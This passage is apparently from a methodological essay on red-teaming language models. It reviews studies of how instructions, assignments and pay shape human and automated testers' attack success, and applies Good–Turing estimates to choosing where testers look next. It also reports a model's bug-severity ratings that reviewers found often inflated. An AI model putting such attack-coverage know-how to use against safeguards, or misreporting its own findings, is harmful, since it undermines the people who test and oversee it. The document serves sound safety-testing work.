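| Creative writing and sexual content | 16% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| AI training and refusals | 3% | 18% | <1% | 11% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | <1% | <1% |
| Gender and race bias | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medical topics | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
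| Advice and recommendations | <1% | <1% | 1% | 30% |
| Images and software | <1% | <1% | 0% | 13% |
| **Three largest clusters together** | 52% | 43% | 56% | 55% |

STAR's testers clearly focused on the subjects their instructions named, but they weren't more spread out overall than testers in the earlier exercises. One passage in the paper describes STAR as less clustered than those exercises, but the caption to its map describes the clustering as similar, and the counts support the caption. More specific instructions changed which subjects the testers concentrated on without making them concentrate more, which is useful if the instructions name the right subjects.

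The last column is a reason to doubt that they did. Advice and recommendations accounted for 30% of the conversations that users flagged, but for less than 1% of the three red-teaming collections combined. Many of the flagged replies may have been unhelpful rather than dangerous, and STAR's testers could not upload files. Still, a team can cover its own list evenly and neglect the problems that users have. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study of red-teaming in practice, found that few red-teamers drew on user research when deciding which harms to test.

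STAR can't show whether directions made attacks less successful, because every tester received them. Among conversations that targeted a demographic group, the model broke the assigned rule in 26% of those where the tester belonged to that group and 29% of those where the tester didn't, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic's undirected testers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful, but they tested different models and judged their own results.

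The model broke at least one rule, assigned or not, in 41% and 35% of the same conversations. Many testers therefore seem to have found failures they weren't looking for. A coverage record should list these failures under the rule the model actually broke, or the team will lose track of them.

### How STAR handled disagreement between judges

Two judges rated each conversation on a four-point scale, from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't", and wrote down their reasons. If their ratings were at least two points apart, a third judge read the conversation and both explanations, then gave a separate rating and explanation. The researchers kept all three ratings instead of taking a majority vote.

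The judges' written reasons showed what they disagreed about, which a two-to-one vote alone wouldn't have done. One recurring question was whether a fictional story that contains a stereotype also promotes it. A team can resolve this kind of ambiguity by rewriting the rule.

Agreement was still only moderate, at 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ganguli and colleagues had reported between 0.32 and 0.55 on a similar scale, depending on whom they included and how they grouped the ratings.

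The number of failures also depended on who judged them. Judges from the targeted group decided the model had broken the rule in 45% of cases, compared with about 39% for other judges. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 30%, which doesn't match its tables.) The gap was clear for hate speech, at 50% against 41%, but for stereotypes it was small enough to be due to chance. Any comparison of directed and undirected testers would therefore need the same judges for both.

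### How instructions affect simulated testers

The wording of an instruction may matter as well as the area it names. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 using people and 190 using software. It found that instructions vary in 13 ways, including length, the range of harms they name, and whether they give examples. Some only ask testers to make the AI behave badly, while others list and define categories of harm.

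The review describes the instructions people have received, but not how those instructions affected results. To study that, the researchers ran a simulation with no human testers:

1. They took five sets of instructions written for people in real exercises.
2. A language model rewrote each set to focus on one of three kinds of harm, at one of three levels of detail. For physical harm, the broad version named only that category, the intermediate version named loss of life, and the narrow version added one specific weapon. This made 45 sets of instructions.
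3. The same model followed each set to write 100 attacks, and an automated method refined them.
4. The researchers ran the attacks on five models, for a total of 22,500 attempts, of which 20,812 gave usable results.
5. Another model scored every reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

The table gives the success rates.

| Harm named | Broad | Intermediate | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
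| Loss of autonomy | 19.2% | 18.9% | 15.3% |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% | 12.5% |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% | 22.7% |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the broadest and narrowest instructions work better than those in between, but narrow instructions beat intermediate ones only for psychological harm. Each kind of harm had only one narrow version, so the results for narrow instructions depend heavily on which three examples the researchers picked. A narrow instruction can fail because the model has strong safeguards against the specific thing it targets. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five models, broad instructions about physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and narrow ones 5.3%.

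The kind of harm named in the instructions affected the success rate almost as much as the choice of model. In the statistical analysis, a typical change of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of model multiplied them by 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The researchers conclude that a red team's coverage is largely decided in advance, so finding few harms in an area reflects the instructions as well as the model.

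Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples, compared with 14.4% when they didn't. The success rate was lower when the instructions defined the harm, at 15.1% compared with 18.7%. These results are weaker evidence because the researchers didn't add examples or definitions to otherwise identical instructions. Two of the five original sets had examples and two had definitions, so other differences between the sets could explain the results. Medium-length instructions did worse than short or long ones, but the researchers didn't control length separately either.

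The main patterns held when a leading commercial model replaced the attacker or the target. That makes the findings more convincing for automated red-teaming, but they may not apply to people. A definition might make an AI attacker too cautious while helping a human tester recognize a subtle failure. People also get tired, respond to pay, and know things from their own lives that the instructions don't mention. Feffer and colleagues cite psychological studies in which telling people to be creative affected their ideas, though the effect depended on the rest of the instructions. They present the simulation as a reason to run studies with people rather than a replacement for them.

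The simulation also measured only the success rate, so it doesn't show which instructions led to the widest range of failures.

### Experiments with human testers

The clearest evidence about human testers comes from work on an older and simpler kind of language model. In an experiment reported in *Beyond Accuracy* (2020), 18 people spent two hours looking for bugs in a model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Six had no guidance, six received a list of abilities to test, such as handling negation or the order of events, and six received both the list and templates for producing many examples quickly. The table gives averages per person.

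| Help provided | Abilities tested | Tests written | Serious bugs found |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| List | 7.5 | 10.2 | 5.5 |
| List and templates | 7.8 | 13.5 | 6.2 |

The list alone raised the rate from 1.1 serious bugs an hour to about 2.8. People with the list wrote more tests, and 54% of those tests exposed a serious bug, compared with 38% for people without it. The testers rated the seriousness of their own findings, but someone who hadn't written any tests gave nearly identical ratings overall. The study's main weakness is that it counted every test with a serious result as a bug, so two tests that exposed the same fault would count twice.

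Templates raised the number of examples in each test from 5 to 198, but added less than one serious bug per person. In this experiment, learning where to look helped people much more than being able to try more variations there.

*Beyond Testers' Biases* (2023) reported a different result with ChatGPT. Twenty graduate students tested how well the model could identify a text's position on feminism or climate change. Each worked for 30 minutes with a tool that suggested related subjects and 30 minutes without it. Half used the tool first, to control for practice.

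With the tool, students identified 58% more subjects, which fell into 48% more groups. But they found failures at the same rate with or without it, about 11 in 25 minutes. The last five minutes of each session were for choosing subjects worth testing later, so some of the additional subjects were never tested.

The researchers expect the tool to help in longer sessions, because students without it increasingly returned to subjects they had already covered. That is plausible, but the experiment was too short to show it. The researchers also counted failing tests without checking how different they were from one another.

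The two studies may disagree because a language model suggested test cases to everyone in the ChatGPT study, while the unguided group in the earlier study had to come up with all their own. A list of neglected areas may be less useful to red-teamers who already use a model to suggest prompts.

Neither study updated its suggestions to steer people away from what others had already done. *Directed Diversity* (Cox, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to do this for people writing short messages to encourage exercise. The software collected 3,666 phrases from health articles and online forums and turned them into embeddings. It then chose phrases that were far apart to show writers as prompts, and could leave out any that were too close to messages people had already written.

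When Cox and colleagues directed people toward different ideas, the resulting messages about exercise could be more varied without being worse, though they took more effort to write. This is the nearest human equivalent to directing red-teamers toward kinds of prompts not yet tried. But nearly any sensible message about exercise is usable, while a new kind of prompt may reveal nothing about a model. The study therefore shows that people can follow such directions, but not that red-teamers would find more failures by doing so.

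### Should a team assign cells?

One reason to assign cells is to reduce duplication. If ten testers each pick one of ten topics at random, they will cover about 6.5 topics on average, because some will pick the same one. Assigning each tester a different topic guarantees that all ten are covered. Free choice probably covers fewer topics than random choice, since people have favorite subjects.

Some repetition is still useful, because a model's replies vary and two people may approach the same topic differently. A team could assign each cell to more than one tester.

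Assignments can also direct testers to groups of people they would otherwise overlook, as STAR's did with combinations of race and gender. Assignments should help with neglected languages too, but STAR doesn't test this, since all its participants lived in the United States and attacked the model only in English. Assigning Portuguese to someone who doesn't speak it won't help, so a team that lists neglected languages also has to recruit people who speak them.

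The most serious objection to giving red-teamers a list is that it narrows their imagination. In the ChatGPT study, students who were given suggestions rarely explored science and technology careers in the feminism task, while students without suggestions did. The researchers think the suggestions may have anchored them. Anthropic's large "Other" category also suggests that people find things a list wouldn't contain.

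But people without a list can test even more narrowly. In the 2020 experiment, the six testers without a list together tried only four kinds of ability, while those with a list covered every kind. A list creates a different risk, because everyone who uses it shares its omissions. Testers without a list may each have worse blind spots, but a large and varied group could partly make up for them.

Testers may also do only enough to mark each cell as covered. Some people in the 2020 experiment tested the right ability but missed bugs because they tried too few variations. Yet the clearest case of careless repetition comes from Anthropic's undirected workers, who earned more by finishing more conversations. STAR paid testers for their time, and its conversations averaged 16 turns. How testers are paid may therefore matter more than whether they are assigned a topic, though no study has varied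 the two separately.

Assignments could also stop a tester from following a promising lead. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) watched 11 industry practitioners use a tool that rewrites prompts from the point of view of a persona. Practitioners who kept editing the resulting prompts had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79), while those who created more personas had fewer (−0.68). One practitioner made nine edits and succeeded four times, while the one who created the most personas made only three edits and never succeeded.

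That pattern suggests that persistence works better than moving quickly from cell to cell. However, testers may keep editing because they are already close to success, and start again because they are getting nowhere. The correlations also come from only 11 people.

Weidinger and colleagues accept that detailed instructions may make it harder for specialists to use their knowledge, and suggest giving them the parameters as inspiration. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of past exercises, found that teams with subject expertise had more open-ended tasks and fewer time restrictions. An assignment could be as loose as "start with medical questions in Portuguese", with the specialist free to choose later questions based on the replies.

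### Leaving time for free exploration

Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of attack types with open exploration, because people may discover types that aren't on the list. One way to do this is to offer suggestions without requiring anyone to follow them. HaCRS did something somewhat similar, giving crowdworkers bonus goals in a game but letting them play as they liked.

Practitioners in the *PersonaTeaming* study valued suggestions for similar reasons. Several said the suggestions helped them escape repetitive patterns, even when they didn't intend to follow them. One read a suggestion about a character's technical skill, thought of professional urgency instead, and used that idea in a successful attack. The study can't show that people did better with suggestions than without them. Everyone worked first by hand, then with fixed categories, and finally with the new tool, so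 they could have improved through practice.

It probably makes sense to let testers explore freely before giving them any directions, so that the list can't anchor their first ideas. In a four-hour session, a tester might spend the first hour exploring, the next two on neglected cells, and the last following up whatever looked promising. The failures found in the first hour would also help test the list. If three out of 20 fit no existing cell, the list is probably missing something that testers can find quite easily.

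Giving testers different starting points may not keep their work varied for long. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes teams of five AI agents that looked for ways to make a model more resistant to attack. Some teams started with five different human ideas, some with one shared idea, and some with none. Across seven runs of each setup, neither kind of guidance showed a clear benefit, and the teams without guidance finished slightly ahead. Any variety the ideas added soon disappeared as the agents settled on one family of methods. These agents were developing defenses, and people may behave differently, but a red team shouldn't assume that varied initial assignments will stop its testers from converging.

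### The experiment that is missing

No published trial appears to have compared coverage-directed and self-directed human red-teaming by the number of distinct failures found per hour. The 2020 experiment is close in design, but it tested a simple classifier and gave testers a fixed list instead of a record of what others had tried.

A proper trial could begin with a coverage map from an earlier round of testing, then divide new testers at random into these groups:

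| Group | What testers receive |
|---|---|
| Self-directed | The goal and safety rules |
| Assigned gaps | The same, plus neglected cells from the map |
| Random cells | The same, plus cells chosen without regard to the map |
| Mixed | Assigned gaps for half the time and free choice for the other half |

The random group is important because testers assigned neglected cells might do better than self-directed testers from having any suggestion at all. The coverage record is useful in itself only if they also do better than testers assigned random cells.

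Every group should have the same number of hours, including time spent reading instructions. The groups should also use the same model version and tools, earn the same hourly pay, and have similar mixes of experience and languages.

The trial should compare teams rather than individuals, because much of the benefit of directions would come from reducing overlap. Suppose each of five testers finds six failures. The team has found six failures if everyone finds the same ones and 30 if there is no overlap, but the average per person is six either way.

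Judges should see the conversations in random order, without knowing which group produced them. Two judges could rate each conversation and call in a third when they disagree, as in STAR. The researchers should also repeat each successful prompt or conversation several times to separate reliable failures from rare ones.

A second set of judges should then sort the successes into distinct failures without seeing the map. If they used its cells as categories, directed teams would have an unfair advantage, because the map used to direct them would also be used to score them. The judges could instead count two conversations as one failure if both led to the same harmful behavior in essentially the same way. In software, two crashes usually count as one bug if a single fix removes both. Developers could try a similar check by training the model against one failure and seeing whether the other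 disappears, although training can also affect unrelated behavior.

The main result should be the number of distinct failures per hour, not the number of successful attacks. The researchers should report severity separately, because one dangerous failure may matter more than ten trivial ones.

A standard approximation gives the size of trial needed for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

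teams per group ≈ 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

If the number of distinct failures varies between teams with a standard deviation of five, detecting a difference of five takes 16 teams per group, and detecting a difference of 2.5 takes 64. If each team has five people working eight hours each, a group of 16 teams would take 640 hours. Two groups would take 1,280 hours, which is less than the 1,614 that STAR's testers spent. Adding the random-cell group would bring the total to 1,920 hours, about a fifth more than STAR.

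## Choosing where the next hour of expert time goes

A red team with a coverage map and a free hour of a specialist's time may be tempted to send the specialist to an empty cell. That isn't always the best choice. The cell may be empty because no sensible prompt fits it, or its failures may be trivial, while a cell with 40 tests may still produce a new kind of failure every few attempts. A rough formula for the value of another test is

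value of a test = chance of something new × (severity + value of what it opens up)

Multiplying this by the number of tests the specialist can run in an hour gives the hour's value. An empty cell means only that nobody has measured the first term there.

The last term matters because one discovery can lead to others. A new style of request that gets past the model's refusals on one subject may work on twenty more, and software can try those variations with little effort, as the fuzzer in HaCRS built on the crowdworkers' winning games. Testers have to judge this value themselves, but they can estimate the chance of finding something new from their own records.

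### Estimating the chance of something new

Suppose a team has run *n* tests and sorted the results into types. The discovery probability is the chance that the next test will produce a type the team hasn't seen. While working on German Enigma ciphers during the Second World War, Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way to estimate this probability without data on the unseen types. Good published the method in 1953.

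Imagine shuffling the tests and asking whether the last one would have been a surprise. It would have been if no other test produced the same type. The share of tests that pass this check is the number of types seen exactly once, *f*₁, divided by the number of tests:

discovery probability ≈ *f*₁ / *n*

The algebra is short. Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that a test produces type *i*. The next test finds something new if it produces a type that all *n* earlier tests missed, which has an expected probability of Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ. The chance of seeing type *i* exactly once in *n* tests is *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, because any one of the *n* tests could be the one that produces it. Adding this up over all types and dividing by *n* gives

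expected value of *f*₁ / *n* = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the same sum with *n* − 1 in place of *n*, so the Good–Turing estimate describes the situation one test earlier. Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier (2011), in *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice*, prove that the estimate is too high by at most 1/*n* on average, which is negligible after a million tests but not after five. *Forking* (2026) points out that the estimate is always 1 after a single test, because the only type seen so far has appeared once.

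Red teams mostly care about new failures, so they can treat all harmless replies as one common type. *f*₁ is then the number of failure types seen exactly once.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought the estimate to fuzzing from ecology, where researchers use it to judge how many species a survey has missed. Each input corresponds to a captured insect, and each path through the program to a species. In one example, AFL fuzzed the image library libjpeg-turbo for 12 hours and ran 63.6 million inputs. At that point 447 paths had received only one input each, so the discovery probability was about 7 in a million. At AFL's speed, a tester could expect a new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, 95 paths had received only one input each, which works out at one new path every 15 minutes.

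AFL's display gave the opposite impression. It showed 18 minutes since the last new path at the 12-hour mark, but only 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark. The time since the last discovery depends so much on luck that estimates based on it could change by a factor of 10,000 within seconds.

The estimate also puts an upper limit on the risk of an undiscovered bug. If no input has crashed the program yet, any crash would be new behavior, so the chance that the next input causes a crash can't be higher than the chance that it does something new. The same argument applies to a region where a red team has found no failures. Counting only failures there would give an estimate of zero, which is too optimistic. The team could instead sort the harmless replies into types, such as flat refusals, partial answers and safe alternatives, and estimate the chance that the next reply is a new type. A first failure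 would be a new type, so its probability can't be higher than that.

### When the search changes as it goes

The derivation assumes that tests are independent and that each *p*ᵢ stays the same. This is true of blind mutation of a fixed set of seeds, but not of coverage-guided fuzzing. In the small program that crashed on "hi", saving "he" made the crash 128 times more likely on the next try, and no one could have predicted that from the earlier record. This problem is called adaptive bias. In the libjpeg-turbo run, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000 after almost six hours, but then it rose sharply, and AFL had found 5,392 by the end of the week.

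Böhme expected the bias to fade as a fuzzer ran out of useful new seeds, and experiments on six programs supported this. But a follow-up, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021), found that the standard estimators substantially understate the risk for coverage-guided fuzzers. An engineer who stopped when the estimated risk looked acceptable might have needed to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach that level of risk.

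Another error makes the estimate too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives the example of a program with a rarely used branch that leads through about a thousand blocks of code. After 99 inputs, four blocks have run exactly once. The hundredth input takes the rare branch, and the count rises to 1,021. Dividing by 100 gives 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. The paper instead counts inputs that reached a block no other input reached. Only three of the 100 did, so the estimate is 0.03. On eight real programs under blind fuzzing, this cut the median error to about a fifth. A red team should likewise count conversations instead of broken rules, because one long conversation can break several rules at once.

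Estimators designed for coverage-guided fuzzing are still inaccurate. In Lee and Böhme's 24-hour runs, one existing method's estimates were too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average, and their own method's were too high by a factor of about 33. In *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues (2026) set out an experiment to check a simpler rule of thumb, that adaptive bias is negligible once the number of types seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice. After 24 hours on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had still not reached that point, with 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice.

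### Adding a bonus for uncertainty

Consider a red team that has tested three regions:

| Region | Tests | Failure types seen once | Estimated chance of a new type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 200 | 4 | 0.02 |
| Fraud | 40 | 6 | 0.15 |
| Insults | 5 | 1 | 0.20 |

Insults rank first only because of one failure in five tests. Böhme cites a result that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/*n* for *n* tests, which allows typical errors of up to 0.07 for medical advice, 0.16 for fraud and 0.45 for insults. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a formula for a wider margin that holds at least 95% of the time, whatever the distribution. That margin is 0.36 either way for 200 tests. For five tests it is more than 2, which gives no information about a probability.

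Bubeck, Ernst and Garivier worked on how to choose when the estimates are this uncertain. Their problem came from electricity grids. An operator has a few minutes to find the faults that could bring down the network, there may be more than 100,000 candidates to simulate, and several computer programs can suggest which to try. (The "experts" in the paper's title are these random generators, not people.) The rule is to try each source once, then always pick the one with the highest score:

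score = *U*ᵢ / *n*ᵢ + *c* × √(ln *t* / *n*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of tests from source *i*, and *t* is the number of the test about to run, counting all sources. *U*ᵢ is the number of interesting results that source *i* has produced exactly once and no other source has produced. The first part of the score is the Good–Turing estimate, except that a result two sources share doesn't count for either. The second part is a bonus that shrinks as a source receives more tests. The constant *c*, which the user must choose, sets the size of the bonus.

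For the three regions, the next test is number 246. The scores are:

| Region | No bonus | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Fraud | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Insults | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Insults rank first in every column, but the bonus affects how long the team keeps testing them. If the next tests on insults find no failures, a team with no bonus will move to fraud after two tests. With *c* = 0.1 it will move after five, and with *c* = 0.5 after 13.

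The bonus can also change the first choice. Suppose the one insult failure is a type already seen several times in the fraud tests. The estimate for insults then falls to zero, and a team using no bonus or a small one should test fraud next. If *c* is above about 0.22, the team should still test insults, because five tests are too few to rule the region out.

A team with time for only one more session might prefer to *subtract* the uncertainty and take the safer option. With *c* = 0.1, fraud would then score 0.11 and insults 0.10. The bonus makes more sense early in a project, when the team has time to use what it learns.

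Bubeck and colleagues prove that, as the number of possible results grows, their rule does as well as a searcher who knows how many interesting results each source still has. The proof assumes that the sources don't overlap, that they are equally large, and that all results within a source are equally likely. No red team's regions meet these conditions. Simulations suggested that the rule also works well when these conditions don't hold, but the simulations still drew results at random.

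### Weighting by severity

The rule treats every new find as equally valuable, whereas a red team would usually trade several new insults for one new piece of dangerous medical advice. A simple change is to multiply each score by a weight for severity. With weights of 8 for medical advice, 2 for fraud and 1 for insults, the table becomes:

| Region | No bonus | *c* = 0.1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
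| Medical advice | 0.16 | 0.29 | **0.82** |
| Fraud | **0.30** | **0.37** | 0.67 |
| Insults | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

Fraud is now the best choice with a small bonus or none, and medical advice is best with a large one. The weight multiplies the bonus too, so even the modest uncertainty left after 200 medical tests becomes important. If reasonable values of *c* give different answers, the team's records can't show which choice is better, and it might as well split the hour.

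The weights must rise steeply with severity if a few serious findings are to count for more than many minor ones. Carlini and colleagues grade crashes in open-source software on five levels, from a basic crash to complete control of the program. In one test, Claude Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes on the two lowest levels and took full control of ten programs. With weights of 1 to 5, the ten takeovers would count for 50 points and the minor crashes for at least 595.

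It also matters who assigns the ratings. Carlini and colleagues report that professional reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating for 89% of 198 bug reports, and were within one level for 98%. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes 27 findings, of which 14 had the wrong severity, 13 of them rated too high. Inflated ratings distort the choice of region only when one region's failures are easier to exaggerate than another's, so a person should check a few ratings from each region before anyone ranks the regions.

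Weights can't account for very rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in a million conversations will almost certainly not appear in 245 tests, and neither will anything that hints at it. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* that no amount of sampling can put an upper limit on the expected harm if an undetectably rare event could cause unlimited damage. A team that worries about such an event has to set aside hours for it without relying on the weights.

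### Regions that nobody has tested

The Good–Turing estimate for an untested region is zero divided by zero, and the bonus is infinite. Bubeck and colleagues deal with this by trying every source once at the start. One test is a poor guide to a region, though, because it can only give an estimate of 0 or 1. A first batch of about ten tests per region would be more useful, but on a fine grid of 625 cells this would take 1,250 hours at STAR's average of 12 minutes per conversation. It is better to merge cells into a few dozen larger regions first and split a region only if it produces failures.

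Another option is to start each region with some imaginary tests based on experience elsewhere. Suppose that regions like these usually yield about one new failure type in the first ten tests. Adding ten tests and one new type to every region gives:

- medical advice: 5/210 = 0.02
- fraud: 7/50 = 0.14
- insults: 2/15 = 0.13
- an untested region: 1/10 = 0.10.

Fraud now ranks slightly ahead of insults, which shows that the single insult failure was weak evidence. The untested region is a reasonable choice but no longer the default. If its failures would be twice as severe as those in fraud, experts should test it first.

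One prompt doesn't make a region well tested. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts Good–Turing to count situations that a machine-learning system has encountered fewer than a chosen number of times, including those it has never encountered.

### People don't sample at random

A fuzzer that mutates seeds blindly comes close to the random draws that the estimate assumes, but human testers behave quite differently.

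Human testers try not to repeat themselves, which can make the estimate too high. Suppose a region contains exactly ten kinds of failure, and one tester finds each of them once in 50 conversations. The estimated chance that the next conversation reveals a new kind is 10/50 = 0.20, but the true chance is zero. The estimate relies on repeated failures as the only sign that a region is running out of new ones. Böhme excludes symbolic execution from his method for the same reason, since it is designed to take a new path with every input.

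Copying, by contrast, lowers the estimate. If five testers share their finds and try each other's tricks, every failure type soon appears more than once and the estimate drops to zero. Zero may even be correct for a team that has stopped trying anything else, but it is weak evidence about the region itself. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) warns that the estimate covers only an attacker with similar or fewer resources and a tool no more efficient than the tester's. The same limit applies here, so a newcomer with different knowledge could find a new failure on the first day.

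Testers also learn as they work, which creates the same kind of adaptive bias that affects fuzzers. A tester who discovers that the model responds badly to a certain tone will use that tone again, which makes related failures more likely. Fuzzers run enough inputs for the effect to fade, but even an exercise as large as STAR produced only a few thousand conversations.

One remedy is to reserve some conversations for measurement. A team might draw one assignment in five at random, hide colleagues' results from the tester, and allow repeats. It would then calculate the estimate from these conversations alone and let testers work as they like in the rest. The drawback is a much smaller sample, since only eight of the 40 fraud tests would count.

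Random assignment with known probabilities also lets a team correct for deliberately testing some tasks more often than users perform them, as Li and colleagues show. If a team samples medical questions at four times their natural rate, each new failure there counts as a quarter of a failure. The team can't make this correction when testers choose their own subjects, because nobody knows how likely each choice was.

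The team can also check its estimates during testing, as Böhme suggests for fuzzing. If the estimate for fraud is 0.15, the team should expect at most three new failure types on average in the next 20 tests. If it finds nine, someone has probably discovered a new approach, and the old estimate is too low. If 0.15 were correct, the team would have only about a 4% chance of finding no new types.

### Deciding which failures are the same

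A team has to decide which failures belong to the same type before it can count the types it has seen once. In the fraud region, a judge who is strict about what counts as a new type might decide that four of the six types seen once are really two types that have each appeared twice. That leaves two types seen once, and the estimate falls from 0.15 to 0.05. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that splitting types too finely raises the estimate, because paraphrases counted separately add types seen only once.

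Biologists have the same trouble with real species. Böhme cites a study in which even experts judging whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee were right only 60% of the time. A red team can't eliminate such disagreements, but it can have the same people sort the failures from every region, without telling them which region each came from. A judge who divides failures into too many types will then at least do so for every region.

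Li and colleagues suggest a definition that is easier to apply. A failure is new if the existing fixes for earlier failures wouldn't prevent it. This definition also ties the estimate to the developer's main concern, how much work remains.

The paper's own aim is to tell a developer when to stop testing. Checking the estimated chance of a new kind of failure every day and stopping at the first low figure is risky, because some low figures are luck. The paper therefore develops an upper limit on that chance that stays valid however often the developer checks. In a test on records of about 5,000 sessions with AI coding agents, whose failures fell into 538 categories, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the chance was below 10%. At 12 minutes each, that many human conversations would take 609 hours, so a small red team can use Good–Turing to help rank regions but can rarely use it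 to certify that one is safe.

But experts don't have to judge every result. In another version of the experiment, a cheap automatic judge labeled all the sessions and a more reliable one checked a random sample. This cut the number of reliable labels from 3,045 to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The trade is good if software runs the sessions and experts only judge them, but bad if experts also have to hold the conversations.

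### Ranking by structure or by expected yield

Good–Turing uses only past results. The compartment weights that guide an analyst to a stuck fuzzer's biggest obstacles instead measure how much code lies behind each one. Red teams would like a similar measure for model behavior, since it would give them the "value of what it opens up" in the formula at the start. But the weights depend on dominance, where every route to a block of code passes through one point, and prompts have no such structure. If the model refuses a role-play about fraud, a tester can approach the same subject through a translation task or a long conversation. No single refusal blocks the whole subject, so there is no fixed amount of behavior behind it to add up.

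An agent's tools are the exception, because a missing tool blocks every failure that depends on it. If the test setup leaves out a payment system, for example, a team can list the failures it can't test and give the missing tool a weight.

The other approach is to predict the yield before testing. When Carlini and colleagues searched for bugs with Mythos Preview, they first had the model rate every file in a project from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants would get a 1, while one that reads raw data from the internet or checks users' passwords might get a 5. They started with the highest-rated files and worked down. They also gave each copy of the model a different file to make it less likely that many copies would find the same bug.

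About a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Carlini and colleagues don't compare the ranking with a random order, so the results don't show how much the ranking helped.

A red team could have a model or a specialist rate its regions in the same way, including the untested regions, for which Good–Turing has no data. But the ratings don't change in response to test results, so a region rated 5 stays at the top even after a hundred fruitless tests. They also reflect what people or models already suspect, so a region that nobody thinks is dangerous may never be tested.

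The team can use the imaginary tests to combine the two methods. A region rated 5 could start with ten imaginary tests and two new failure types, and a region rated 1 with ten imaginary tests and no new failure types. Real results would soon outweigh these starting figures. The team should also spend perhaps one hour in ten on low-rated regions chosen at random. If testers find new failures in those hours as often as in the others, the ratings are no better than chance and the team should stop using them.
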